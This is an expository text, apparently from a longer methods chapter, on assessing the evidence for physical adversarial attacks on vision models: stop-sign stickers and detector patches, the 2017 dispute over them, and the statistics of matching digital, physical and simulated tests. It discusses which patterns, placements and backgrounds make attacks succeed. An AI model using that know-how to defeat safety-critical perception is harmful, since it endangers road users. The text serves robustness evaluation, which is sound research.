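Attackers also choose the patterns and conditions that work best. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can print ten patterns, test them on a car of the same model, keep the best one and wait for favorable light. An average over random patterns and places would understate the danger from this attacker, so researchers have good reason to look for the attack's best case.

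An attacker could make many of the choices that researchers make in published tests. Eykholt and colleagues first let their algorithm alter the whole sign, then placed their stickers on the regions where it had concentrated its changes. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) reports success rates of 95.9% with the patch on a toy car's hood, 94.2% on the door and 83% on the trunk. For an attacker who can reach the hood, the 95.9% rate is the relevant one.

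This defence covers only choices the attacker could make before knowing the outcome.

| Choice | Could the attacker make it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Pattern, print and position on the object | Yes |
| Which sign or object to attack | Yes |
| Time of day | Yes, but not the exact light |
| Distance and angle | Partly, for a fixed camera; a passing car sees the sign from many distances |
| Which frames the system uses | No |
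| How the system crops the image | No |
| Which runs count | No |

Yuan and Zhang similarly describe an attacker who can't change the patch after deployment and doesn't fully control the distance, the angle or the camera's position.

Choosing a different patch for each image can raise an attack's success rate. In a digital experiment, Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each of 24 images, and all 24 attacks succeeded, even with printable colours. The single printable decal they had designed for every vehicle succeeded in only 10 of the same images. No one can change the decal on a vehicle for every frame, and the researchers describe the separate patches as an upper bound, not an attack.

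The relevant success rate also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with access to C2 could test all six patterns and keep one that worked, so the best pattern's success rate applies. The average over all six is more relevant for someone without access, who would have to guess.

Black-box attackers can also screen patterns digitally. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) first produced successful digital attacks on different people's faces, then tested the patches physically. Its physical success rate therefore applies only to cases that passed the digital stage. If, for example, the digital attack succeeded for 60% of people and the printed patch worked for 80% of those, the whole procedure would succeed for 48% of everyone.

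Digital screening can also favor a design that works less well in physical tests. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) compares patches placed on cars with patches placed around them. The patches around the cars did better in digital tests but worse in physical ones.

When researchers select something an attacker could also select, such as the best patch, they still need to test it again and report the new score. A patch selected because it scored 8 out of 10 may have a lower true success rate, and an attacker using it on the road would get that lower rate.

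An attack sometimes needs only one good frame. If a door unlocks as soon as a camera matches a face, an attack that works in 5% of frames may succeed on most attempts. A team should then report the share of complete attempts with at least one match, compared with the same share for people without the patch. The team should measure this share directly, because the calculated 95% chance of at least one match in 60 frames depends on the frames being independent.

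## What photographs and demonstration videos prove

A photograph of a successful attack is evidence that the attack can work, but almost no evidence of how often it works. In the opening figure of *Adversarial Patch*, a printed sticker lies on a table and the classifier VGG16 labels the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. If the photograph is genuine, the sticker worked on VGG16 at least once. The researchers could have taken the same picture whether the sticker worked in nearly every scene or in one scene out of fifty.

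The paper claims that the patches can attack any scene, even if the attacker doesn't know the lighting, camera angle or type of classifier. A photograph of one table can't support a claim about every scene. It also doesn't test an unknown classifier, because the researchers optimised this patch with full access to the models they were attacking.

### When one success is enough

Security researchers have a good reason to publish single successes. A claim that a system is safe covers every case, so one counterexample refutes it. For example, one sticker that makes a detector miss a stop sign disproves the claim that no sticker can, even if many earlier attempts failed.

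A photograph or video of a missed stop sign refutes only the claim that a detector never misses one, and few engineers would claim that. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that the best detectors miss some ordinary signs, and that signs also blow over or are missing altogether. Designers of self-driving cars therefore have to plan for missed signs anyway. An attacker could also put a bag over the sign or knock it down, with much less effort and expertise than an optimised sticker requires. Designers learn little from a single missed sign. They would learn more if a sticker made misses much more common, but showing that requires a success rate and a comparison with a clean sign.

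A single success needs some support even to prove that an attack is possible. The error should recur when someone repeats the test with the same object, because an attacker can't rely on a fluke. The attacker also has to be able to arrange the conditions in which the error occurs. A pattern that works only when the camera is 20 centimetres away is no use against a passing car. Finally, the pattern itself has to cause the error.

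### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

Two groups argued in 2017 about whether physical attacks could fool detectors, and much of their disagreement came from confusing whether an attack can work with how often it works. In July, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera defeats these attacks. They expected each pattern to work only over a narrow range of distances. A car's camera records a sign from many distances, so a majority vote over the frames would still detect the sign.

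The group took 100 photographs of stop signs, cropped them and used three standard methods to make altered versions that would fool the detector YOLO. They printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The paper reports percentages, which match the counts below. A sign is considered hidden if YOLO detected the clean print at that distance but missed the altered one.

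| Method | Detected at 0.5 m, of 100 | Hidden at 0.5 m, of 65 | Detected at 1.5 m, of 100 | Hidden at 1.5 m, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean print) | 65 | – | 28 | – |
| Fast Sign | 57 | 14 | 29 | 5 |
| Iterative | 29 | 44 | 27 | 4 |
| L-BFGS | 34 | 32 | 33 | 2 |

At half a metre, the iterative method hid 44 of the 65 signs that YOLO detected in the clean prints. YOLO detected the altered print but missed the clean one for only eight signs, so random errors can't explain the difference. At 1.5 metres, the method hid four signs and the reverse happened for three, which looks like chance.

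These results support the group's view that distance weakens the attacks, but the support is limited because YOLO missed 72 of the 100 clean prints at 1.5 metres, leaving few signs for an attack to hide. Despite the paper's reassuring title, the results also show that printed attacks fooled a detector at one distance.

For a road test, the group attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it "several times", recording two frames per second. At 20 mph, a car covers about 4.5 metres between frames, so each approach would have produced few useful images. YOLO misread one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames. The paper doesn't state the number of drives or frames.

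Later that month, Evtimov and colleagues released their stop-sign posters and stickers, which fooled classifiers. In October, Lu's group ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the Evtimov team's photographs and videos. They reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs and found the altered signs in the videos about as well as real ones.

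Using the attack researchers' own footage was a good choice, because nobody could blame the result on a badly made sign or poor filming. The group also asked for full-resolution copies of the videos, on which YOLO did better. With only the low-resolution copies, a viewer might have attributed misses to the stickers when small, blurry images caused them.

The paper links to 12 videos of detector output but gives no frame counts. It describes the effects as so strong that there was "no point in significance testing". This seems reasonable, although frame counts would have shown how close "about as well" was. The videos show two detectors processing the same small set of recordings, so they are not 12 independent tests.

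In the October test, the signs did not fool either of the two detectors. Evtimov and colleagues had designed the signs to fool classifiers, so the test couldn't show whether a sign designed to fool a detector would succeed. Lu's group claimed only that there was no evidence yet of a physical object that could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune.

Read literally, that statement did not account for their own results at half a metre. They thought a pattern that works only occasionally was more likely to exist, so they seem to have meant one that keeps working as the distance, angle and light change. Stating how often a pattern must work before it "fools a detector" would have removed much of the disagreement.

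Lu's group also argued that the classifier attack had succeeded partly because close cropping of the signs had removed most of the changes in size and angle that a detector has to handle. When Evtimov and colleagues later tested their block stickers with roughly random crops, the stickers produced the target label less often than before, but LISA-CNN still gave a wrong label 90% of the time and GTSRB-CNN did so every time. Close cropping had therefore raised the targeted success rate, but it does not fully explain the attack's success.

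### Both sides build attacks on detectors

In December, the attack team replied with stickers designed for YOLO v2, which they tested with "several pictures" and one short video (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*). YOLO detected the sign in the video only when the camera was close. The team ran the same video through Faster R-CNN and reported that the stickers fooled it in many frames, but gave no frame counts. They promised a fuller paper.

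In October, Lu's group had written that no one had shown a physical object that fooled a detector. One genuine video of a detector missing a sign for most of an approach was enough to change that, but it was too little evidence to estimate how often the stickers would work on another day or another street.

The same month, three members of the sceptical group built their own attack on object detectors, described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They printed three full-size patterns, stuck them on a real stop sign and filmed them from a car, with a clean sign nearby for comparison. All three patterns had fooled Faster R-CNN in digital tests, but only one clearly worked once printed.

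| Pattern | Clean sign detected | Patterned sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 109 of 187 frames (58%) | 121 of 185 frames (65%) |
| Second | 77 of 159 frames (48%) | 86 of 201 frames (43%) |
| Third | 151 of 205 frames (74%) | 78 of 209 frames (37%) |

The clean sign was 20 inches across and the patterned ones were 30. A smaller sign is harder to detect, so the comparison probably understates the effect of the patterns.

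The third pattern, by far the most conspicuous, also depended heavily on its surroundings. The group printed a darker and a brighter version and filmed each against trees and against the sky.

| Version and background | Clean sign detected | Patterned sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| Darker, trees | 42 of 42 frames | 12 of 42 frames |
| Brighter, trees | 29 of 35 frames | 1 of 35 frames |
| Darker, sky | 60 of 67 frames | 43 of 67 frames |
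| Brighter, sky | 20 of 61 frames | 22 of 65 frames |

Faster R-CNN missed the brighter version of the sign in 34 of 35 frames in front of trees, so a clip of that test would make an excellent demonstration. Against the sky, the same version was no harder to detect than the clean sign. The paper illustrates the attack's success with a sequence filmed against trees, and acknowledges in the caption that poor contrast with the tree may have helped. Readers can judge the sequence fairly because the paper also reports the results for the sky.

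Lu and colleagues also tried patterns that covered only part of the sign, as stickers would, but these rarely fooled the detector, even in digital tests. In the same month, the attack team released stickers that worked. One group's failure to build an attack is weak evidence that nobody else can, especially when the methods are only a few months old.

Eykholt and colleagues published frame counts for their attack in 2018. In each test, they filmed several seconds of video, starting 30 feet from the sign and continuing until it was out of view. They had optimised the patterns only on YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN results show how well the patterns transferred to another detector.

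| Place and pattern | YOLO v2 missed the sign | Faster R-CNN missed the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors, poster | 202 of 236 frames (86%) | 189 of 220 frames (86%) |
| Indoors, stickers | 210 of 247 frames (85%) | 146 of 248 frames (59%) |
| Outdoors, poster | 156 of 215 frames (73%) | 84 of 209 frames (40%) |
| Outdoors, stickers | 146 of 230 frames (63%) | 47 of 249 frames (19%) |

Both groups had suggested that a car would act on the majority of its frames. By that standard, the attack hid the sign from YOLO v2 in all four tests but from Faster R-CNN only indoors. The sceptics were therefore wrong to doubt that a physical pattern could hide a sign from a detector for most of an approach, but they had good reason to doubt that the effect would hold across detectors and places.

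The 19% may not show any attack effect, because the tables have no counts for a clean sign. In the December videos by Lu and colleagues, Faster R-CNN missed the clean sign in 26% to 52% of frames. That sign was smaller and the filming conditions differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a detector can miss an ordinary sign in many frames. Faster R-CNN also had a detection threshold of 80%, compared with 10% for YOLO v2, and a higher threshold makes misses more common for any sign.

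Eykholt and colleagues wrote that they ran the same videos through both detectors, but the frame totals for the outdoor sticker test are 230 and 249, and they don't explain the difference. It's too small to change the main results, but readers couldn't have noticed it in a demonstration clip.

Neither side tested a complete driving system, and Eykholt and colleagues called the attack's effect on such a system an open question. Wang and colleagues later drove production cars past rebuilt signs from such attacks, and most of the signs did not fool the cars.

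### Would the error have happened anyway?

In their July 2017 paper, Lu and colleagues explained two similar errors differently. They attributed the sports ball to ordinary detector error. The other error came from a laboratory video of a poster showing a clean sign and an altered sign. When the camera was about 20 centimetres away, YOLO labelled the altered sign a toilet at one particular angle, again in two frames. Lu and colleagues attributed this error to the altered pattern.

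In the researchers' experience, ordinary errors were random and errors caused by an attack were consistent, so taking several images in the same setting would usually tell them apart. That rule is sensible, but two frames are very little to apply it to. The toilet is the more convincing case, because YOLO still detected the clean sign in the same video.

A detector's consistent failure doesn't prove that an optimised pattern caused it. In the vase experiment by Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero, YOLOv2 missed the vase in all 500 frames of seven scenes when the only thing in front of it was a plain white square. A video of any of those scenes would have appeared to show an attack that worked in every frame.

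Ordinary damage can also make a detector misread a sign. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which presents a physical attack on Faster R-CNN, includes a figure of unusual stop signs from a standard image collection. Some are in another language, some have graffiti or stickers, and others are partly hidden by the weather. A person would recognise all of them, but the detector misread them even though nobody had optimised them to fool it. A photograph of a detector misreading a stickered sign therefore doesn't show that the design of the stickers mattered.

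The paper calls these signs "a curated set", which is enough for the figure's purpose of showing that such errors exist. To show that detectors often misread damaged signs, the paper would have had to report how many damaged signs were in the collection and what share of them the detector misread.

A second video showing the unaltered object is an easy way to rule out some of these explanations. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024), researchers filmed a drive past an original stop sign and others past printed attacks. None of the six baseline models gave the original sign the attacker's target label. The models therefore probably would not have produced that label without the attack, but a test with a plain sticker would still be needed to show that the pattern mattered.

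### When another team repeats the attack

A successful replication by another team is much better evidence than more footage from the original team, because it involves new prints, a new camera and people with less reason to want the attack to work. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) recreated the black and white block stickers and tested them on the original LISA-CNN classifier. LISA-CNN misclassified the stickered sign in every photograph, giving the target label in 95.56% of them. It classified every clean sign in the same collection correctly.

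The original team had reached the target label in 15 of 15 photographs. The two results agree well, and together they leave little doubt that the stickers can fool LISA-CNN. But because the second team used the same trained network, its result is no evidence about other classifiers. The 2024 drive-by tests are more useful there. In those tests, the attacks generally worked better on networks trained on the American LISA dataset, which the researchers attributed to the dataset's smaller size. More visible patterns also generally worked better than inconspicuous ones.

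Retesting a commercial car is harder because the manufacturer can change its software at any time, so a demonstration should come with the car's model, software version and date. Summaries often drop these details. Wei and colleagues write in their survey that extensive experiments show Tesla's Autopilot following a false lane into oncoming traffic. That sentence doesn't include the number of drives or the software version, so a reader can't tell from it how reliable the attack was or whether current cars are still vulnerable.

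### From the experiment to the headline

Both sides of the stop-sign dispute made stronger claims in the parts of their work that most people would read than in the rest. The title of the July 2017 paper says there is no need to worry, but its conclusion says only that a preliminary experiment shows "we might not need to worry" in many real circumstances.

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) described their attack for a wider audience in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, a post on the blog of Berkeley's AI research group. They reported that YOLO failed to perceive the sign in "almost all the frames" of their video. They added that a real autonomous vehicle "would not see" such a sign, possibly leading to a crash.

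The next year, the team published lower counts for the stickers, at 85% of frames indoors and 63% outdoors. The post may still have described its own video accurately, because these counts may come from different recordings and the 2018 tests used a lower detection threshold, which made the attack harder. The claim about a real vehicle is a bigger problem because the team had fed a video to a detector and had not tested a vehicle. In their 2018 paper, they were much more cautious about what this meant for a car.

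That paper also includes a picture that makes one of its attacks look more reliable than it was. Besides hiding real signs, the team designed stickers to make YOLO v2 detect stop signs that weren't there, and put several copies on a cupboard and an office wall. The caption of a sample frame describes four stickers as "reliably recognized as Stop signs", but over several videos YOLO detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames. Eykholt and colleagues give this range in the text, call the results preliminary and explain that the attack was sensitive to the stickers' size, their surroundings and the camera's movement.

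Readers can check whether a claim goes beyond what was measured. If a detector missed a sign in most frames of a video, the claim that a car would fail to detect the sign is still a prediction, because that also depends on the car's camera, its software and how it combines frames.

### Captions in recent papers

Some recent papers still use example pictures to support claims about reliability. Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe their patch as "consistently" successful but give no counts from physical tests. They present two sets of pictures. For the first, they printed images that already contained the patch and photographed the prints. This tests whether the attack survives a printer and a camera, but not whether it works on a real object. For the second, they placed printed patches in real scenes and showed detections with and without the patches.

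They also write that experiments in both digital and physical settings show their patch "consistently outperforms" earlier attacks. Their physical pictures can't support this comparison because none of them shows an earlier attack. The pictures don't show a plain patch either, although the digital tests had grey, white and random-noise controls.

Readers can check such a claim against the scores from the digital tests, but they cannot run the same check on the photographs. Zhu and colleagues tested three detectors on two datasets and measured average precision, for which a lower score means a stronger attack. Their patch had the lowest score in five of the six cases. In the sixth, an older attack called AdvPatch reduced YOLOv5's score to 18.55, compared with 19.15 for the new patch. The difference is tiny, but it makes "consistently" slightly too strong.

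Shrestha and colleagues were more careful in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. Their captions describe pictures of successful attacks as a selected sample and state how many cases the sample came from. This takes one sentence and stops readers from mistaking the best cases for typical ones. Such a caption works best alongside the overall success rate, because a large pool could contain many successes or only the few pictured.

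The same paper also shows a case in which the attack backfired. On a pickup, the optimised decals reduced the overlap between the predicted and true vehicle areas, but on a box truck they increased it, improving the model's prediction. Showing only the successful attacks would have hidden this difference between vehicles.

Shrestha and colleagues found that their printed decal hid the vehicle in one pair of photographs. If they had published only that pair, it would have been a genuine and convincing before-and-after picture of a physical attack working. But they also reported that the decal failed in the other 22 eligible pairs.

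## Comparing physical results with digital robustness results

Suppose a sticker fools a classifier in 85% of photographs, and a digital benchmark gives the same classifier a robust accuracy of 50%, meaning the digital attacks succeeded half the time. The two figures measure different things, and the physical one usually comes from far fewer trials, so they don't show that the sticker is the stronger attack.

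### Worst case and average case

Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure. The attacker designs a new change for every test image, and an image counts toward accuracy only if the model still classifies it correctly under the strongest change the attacker could find within the allowed limit. A physical success rate is usually an average over several scenes for one object, which can't be redesigned between photographs.

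This difference alone can produce a large gap. Suppose an attacker has four patterns, and each fools a model on only one of four photographs, a different one for each pattern. The attacker succeeds every time if they can choose a pattern for each photograph, which makes the robust accuracy 0%, but only 25% of the time if they have to print one pattern and use it everywhere. Shrestha and colleagues found a gap of this kind. Their separately optimised patches succeeded on all 24 images, while their single decal succeeded on only 10.

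Digital and physical attacks also have different limits. In *ARMOR++*, the standard setting lets a digital attack change every colour value in the image by up to 8 levels out of 255. A sticker can turn white paint black, but only in the area it covers. A model could resist one kind of change and fail against the other, and no formula converts a limit on colour change into a limit on area.

"Attack success rate" can refer to different calculations. If a model classifies 80% of clean images and 50% of attacked images correctly, the rate is 50% when it includes every error, but 37.5% when it includes only images the model originally classified correctly. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a simulated benchmark of physical attacks, defines success as the percentage drop in a detection score, which is closer to the second calculation.

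Some digital tests do measure an average for one fixed pattern. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered logos and signs so that a classifier would read them as particular traffic signs. They applied 100 random changes of brightness, perspective and size to each design and counted the labels the classifier gave. This is much closer to a physical success rate than robust accuracy is. However, the 100 versions all come from one image, and the researchers had optimised the designs against the same kinds of change, so the test shows little about conditions they did not simulate. They also report success rates above 90% in drive-by tests.

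### The difference in precision

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 10,000 test images, while a team running physical tests might manage 50 independent trials. The table shows 95% margins of error for a rate near 50%, calculated with the textbook formula.

| Trials | Calculation | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 images | 1.96 × √(0.25 / 10,000) | ±1.0 point |
| 50 physical trials | 1.96 × √(0.25 / 50) | ±13.9 points |

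A team that ran 20 independent physical trials a day would need about 500 days to match the precision of the digital result. If the physical rate is 55% and the digital rate is 50%, the difference is well within the physical result's margin of error.

The ±1 point covers only the chance variation from which images were in the test set. A badly run attack makes the model look more robust than it is, however many images a team uses. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a system for testing digital attacks. In its tests, an attack called APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 when run from one software library and 26% from another. These scores are not success rates but measures of how close an attack comes to the best known result. They still show that the choice of library can matter much more than sampling error.

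### What digital papers report

AttackBench addresses several problems that physical tests also have. It runs every attack on the same models with the same computing budget, measured by how many times the attack computes a model's prediction or the gradient used to change the pixels. It also keeps the best altered image found within the budget instead of the last one.

AttackBench plots robust accuracy against the size of the allowed change. Results at a single size can mislead, because one attack may be better at small changes and another at large ones. It combines the best results from all attacks into one curve and scores each attack by how closely its own curve follows the combined one. Cinà and colleagues used this method to compare 102 attacks on nine networks.

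Digital papers often omit error bars too. Cinà and colleagues give their scores without confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether a small difference between two attacks would hold in a new sample of images. The main results table in *PADetBench* gives recall (the share of objects detected) to three decimal places for 48 detectors, also without intervals. The omission matters less with large samples than in a test with 15 photographs, but large samples don't justify reporting a third decimal place.

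*ARMOR++* follows better practice. In its main comparison, the paper tests the ARMOR attack and its successor, ARMOR++, against a fake-face detector on the same 713 images. ARMOR succeeded on 39.6% of them (Wilson interval 36.1% to 43.2%) and ARMOR++ on 44.3% (40.7% to 48.0%).

The evidence for a difference is strong even though these intervals overlap. ARMOR++ alone succeeded on 74 images and ARMOR alone on 40. The exact McNemar test on these disagreements gives p = 0.0019, and the 95% interval for the difference is 1.9 to 7.7 percentage points. Checking only whether the separate intervals overlap would have missed this result, because that check doesn't account for both attacks being tested on the same images, some of which were easy for both.

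The researchers compared ARMOR++ with 12 other attacks. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. They therefore used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. All 12 differences remained significant. A paper on physical attacks that compares one patch with several others needs the same correction.

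*ARMOR++* is less careful about a second dataset of 200 images, where the success rates were 30.5% and 27.0%. The paper calls this difference non-significant because the intervals overlap, although they also overlapped in the main comparison. Significance depends on the images where only one attack succeeded. If ARMOR++ alone succeeded on seven images and ARMOR alone on none, the exact p-value would be 1.6%. A split of 20 to 13, which is about the rate of disagreement in the main dataset, would give a p-value of about 30%. The difference is probably non-significant, but the overlap doesn't establish that.

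### Making a digital copy of each photograph

Researchers often compare digital and physical results measured on different images. In an early example, *APRICOT* (2019) inserted each patch digitally into 15 images from a standard collection, then built its own collection by photographing the printed patches in other places. For one group of patches, the scores on three detectors were 0.72, 0.62 and 0.78 in the digital test and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.29 in the physical one.

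Printing and lighting probably explain much of this drop, but the scenes changed too. The patches worked better when they took up more of the image, so a difference in apparent size could widen or narrow the gap. The paper treats the digital scores as an upper limit on physical performance, which is reasonable when the scenes match but could fail if the patches looked larger in the photographs than in the digital images.

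A fair comparison uses the same model and pattern in both tests and pairs every physical capture with a digital copy. Researchers photograph the scene without the patch, then attach the printed patch and photograph it again without moving the camera. They then paste the digital pattern into the first photograph at the position, size and angle of the printed one. The second photograph and the digital copy show the same scene, so any consistent difference between them comes from printing, the way light falls on the patch, or the camera.

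The patch size has to match closely between the digital and physical tests. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that patches worked digitally but not once printed. In a purely digital follow-up, shrinking the image or the patch to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely. If the patch is 10% too large in the digital test, researchers could therefore blame printing for a failure caused by scale.

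Physical and digital tests also need the same success rule. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed ones lowered it only to 0.90. The printed patches had less than a quarter of the digital patches' effect on confidence, but the averages don't give a success rate. An average of 0.66 could mean that the detectors found every object with a confidence of 0.66, in which case the attack never succeeded at a detection threshold of 0.5. It could also mean that they missed about a third of the objects and were as confident as before about the rest.

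Rates from different papers are even harder to compare. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that 98 of 113 robotics papers stated what they counted as a success, and no two used the same criterion. Taking the physical and digital rates from one experiment avoids this problem if the team uses the same denominator for both. For example, a team that counts only scenes where the model detects the clean object should count the same scenes in both tests.

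With matched captures, a team can calculate an interval for the gap itself. Suppose it tests one patch in 50 independent scenes and gets these results.

| | Printed patch succeeds | Printed patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| Digital copy succeeds | 28 | 12 |
| Digital copy fails | 2 | 8 |

The digital success rate is 80% and the physical rate is 60%. Their separate Wilson intervals, 67% to 89% and 46% to 72%, overlap, but the Bonett–Price interval for the difference runs from 5 to 33 points, so the data show a gap of very uncertain size. If the team took several photographs in each scene, it should average the differences within each scene before computing the interval.

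A gap between digital and physical results can also change which method looks best. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences on 540 photographs of printed patches. Defences that did well digitally generally did well physically too, but one of them, PAD, fell behind many others. PAD found and removed the patches, but it also mistook people for patches. An average gap across all defences would not have shown that PAD fell behind.

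### When can a team claim that the results agree?

With fewer trials, the confidence intervals for physical and digital success rates are more likely to overlap. Three physical successes in three trials give an interval that overlaps with almost any digital result. This overlap is not evidence that the digital test predicts physical performance, because the true physical rate could be 30% or 95%. A non-significant difference has the same weakness. For example, the 21 failed pairs in Shrestha and colleagues' study did not rule out the simulated rate.

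An equivalence test checks whether the gap between the digital and physical success rates is small enough not to matter. The team first chooses the largest gap it would accept, such as 10 percentage points in either direction. It then tests two hypotheses, that the digital rate is at least 10 points above the physical rate and that it is at least 10 points below, and claims equivalence only if it can reject both. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −10 and +10 points.

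Suppose the digital and printed patches give different results in 10 of 50 scenes, with each patch succeeding alone in five. The two success rates are identical, but the 90% interval for the difference between them is about ±11 percentage points, which is too wide to show equivalence within 10 points. With 200 scenes and each patch succeeding alone in 20, the interval is about ±5 points, which is narrow enough.

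Such a test will probably need many scenes. If the true gap is zero and the two versions disagree in 20% of scenes, about 170 scenes give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points. Reducing the acceptable gap to 5 points quadruples the number of scenes needed.

The acceptable gap should depend on how people will use the digital test. An error of 10 percentage points may not matter to a team choosing between patches with success rates of 20% and 80%, but it would matter a great deal to a team claiming that an attack succeeds on less than 5% of attempts. A team also has to choose the gap before seeing the data, since otherwise it could make the gap just large enough for its results to pass.

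### The case for simulation

Lian and colleagues argue that fair outdoor comparisons are nearly impossible. Physical experiments take a lot of time and money, and the sun moves between tests of one patch and the next. In their example of a published comparison, the camera angle and shadows differ between the attacks, and either difference could affect a detector. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* had already suggested a shared test platform built on a driving simulator such as CARLA, partly because real weather and light are hard to reproduce.

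*PADetBench* uses CARLA to test every attack under identical conditions. It renders 7,200 images per attack, covering every combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three places. It also renders clean objects and objects with random noise as controls, and runs more than 8,000 evaluations on 48 detectors in total. No outdoor team could do this, and because the conditions match exactly, it is easy to see how one factor, such as distance, changes the result.

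The margin of error for a simulated success rate doesn't account for errors in the simulation. If the 7,200 images were a random sample, a success rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points. But if CARLA renders the pattern more sharply than a real camera would and the true rate is 45%, more images would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The images also show just three objects in three places, so they are much less varied than one would expect from 7,200 images.

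Lian and colleagues found lower success rates than the original papers reported. They suggest that this is because newer detectors are more robust and their own conditions are more demanding. Both explanations are plausible, but inaccurate rendering could also have weakened the attacks. Without matching photographs in their main experiments, Lian and colleagues can't separate these causes.

Exact alignment is also less necessary than Lian and colleagues suggest. If a team tests its patches in random order, changes in sunlight add noise but don't systematically favour one patch, so the team just needs more trials. Close alignment is possible indoors. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* combines its on-screen patches with life-sized cardboard people in a laboratory with controlled lighting. This setup is less realistic, since cardboard people don't move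 and the light never changes.

Measuring simulation error requires real photographs. Yuan and Zhang compared two kinds of digital test with physical captures in seven scenes. Pasting the patch into flat images gave 93.54% agreement with the overall physical success rate, and their reconstructed 3D scenes gave 99.30%. Despite the high overall agreement, the flat-image test could show a high success rate in close views from steep angles, where the printed patch almost never worked.

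A simulator's overall success rate can match the physical rate even when its individual predictions are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a printed patch worked in 25 of 50 scenes, a simulator that predicted the wrong result in every scene would still match the overall rate of 50%. Teams should therefore report agreement for each distance and angle, and for each capture.

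### Combining simulated and real trials

A team can use a few real trials to correct the results of a large simulation. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces SureSim, a robotics method that does this with an existing statistical technique called prediction-powered inference. No published study appears to have used SureSim for physical attacks. It would suit them well, because physical attack research also combines real trials that are hard to run with simulated trials that are easy to run.

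The team runs n trials both in reality and in simulation, and N more in simulation only. The simplest version of the estimate is:

estimated real rate = average of the N extra simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs

The second term, called the rectifier, measures the simulation's error and corrects for it. Badithela and colleagues prefer a version that also includes the simulated half of each pair in the first average, which makes little difference when N is large.

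Suppose a team renders a patch in 2,000 scenes and it succeeds in 60% of them. The team also tests the printed patch in 40 other scenes and renders the patch in those same 40. The simulated patch succeeds in 25 of the 40 (62.5%) and the real one in 19 (47.5%). The difference, or rectifier, is −15 points, so the estimated real rate is 60 − 15 = 45%.

The approximate 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the simulated results / N)

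The variance of the differences depends on how often simulation and reality disagree. The table shows three ways the same totals of 25 and 19 could arise. With the 40 real trials alone, the margin would be ±15.5 points.

| Only the simulated patch succeeds | Only the real patch succeeds | Estimated real rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 scenes | 0 scenes | 45% | ±11.3 points |
| 8 scenes | 2 scenes | 45% | ±14.9 points |
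| 13 scenes | 7 scenes | 45% | ±21.5 points |

In the first case, the 40 pairs are as informative as about 75 real trials. In the second, the simulation hardly helps, and in the third it makes the estimate worse. The simulator is too optimistic by 15 points in all three cases, so the harm comes from its unpredictable errors rather than this consistent bias.

The method therefore saves real trials only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results themselves. If simulated and real results are equally variable, their correlation has to exceed 0.5. For an attack that works about half the time, simulation and reality should then disagree in fewer than about a quarter of scenes. For an attack that works 5% of the time, the limit is about 5% of scenes, so the method is hard to use when successes are rare.

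Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, scoring partial successes between 0 and 1. Each experiment used 60 pairs and 700 to 2,100 extra simulations. One of the control programs was π0, a general-purpose robot model.

| Experiment | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program trained on one task | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
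| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last experiment, the robot's average score was 0.98, so there was almost no variation for the simulation to predict. In the first, the variances alone implied a saving of nearly half the real trials, but the actual saving was smaller, probably because Badithela and colleagues used intervals that guarantee coverage even in small samples. The margins in the patch example rely on a normal approximation, so they are somewhat optimistic.

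Extra simulations also help little. In the best case for the patch, increasing the simulated scenes from 2,000 to an unlimited number would reduce the margin only from 11.3 to 11.1 points. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 40 pairs, and only more real trials or a better simulator can reduce it. Badithela and colleagues improved their simulator's predictions by averaging over 20 slightly different starting positions for each real one. A patch team could similarly render each scene with small shifts in camera position and average the results.

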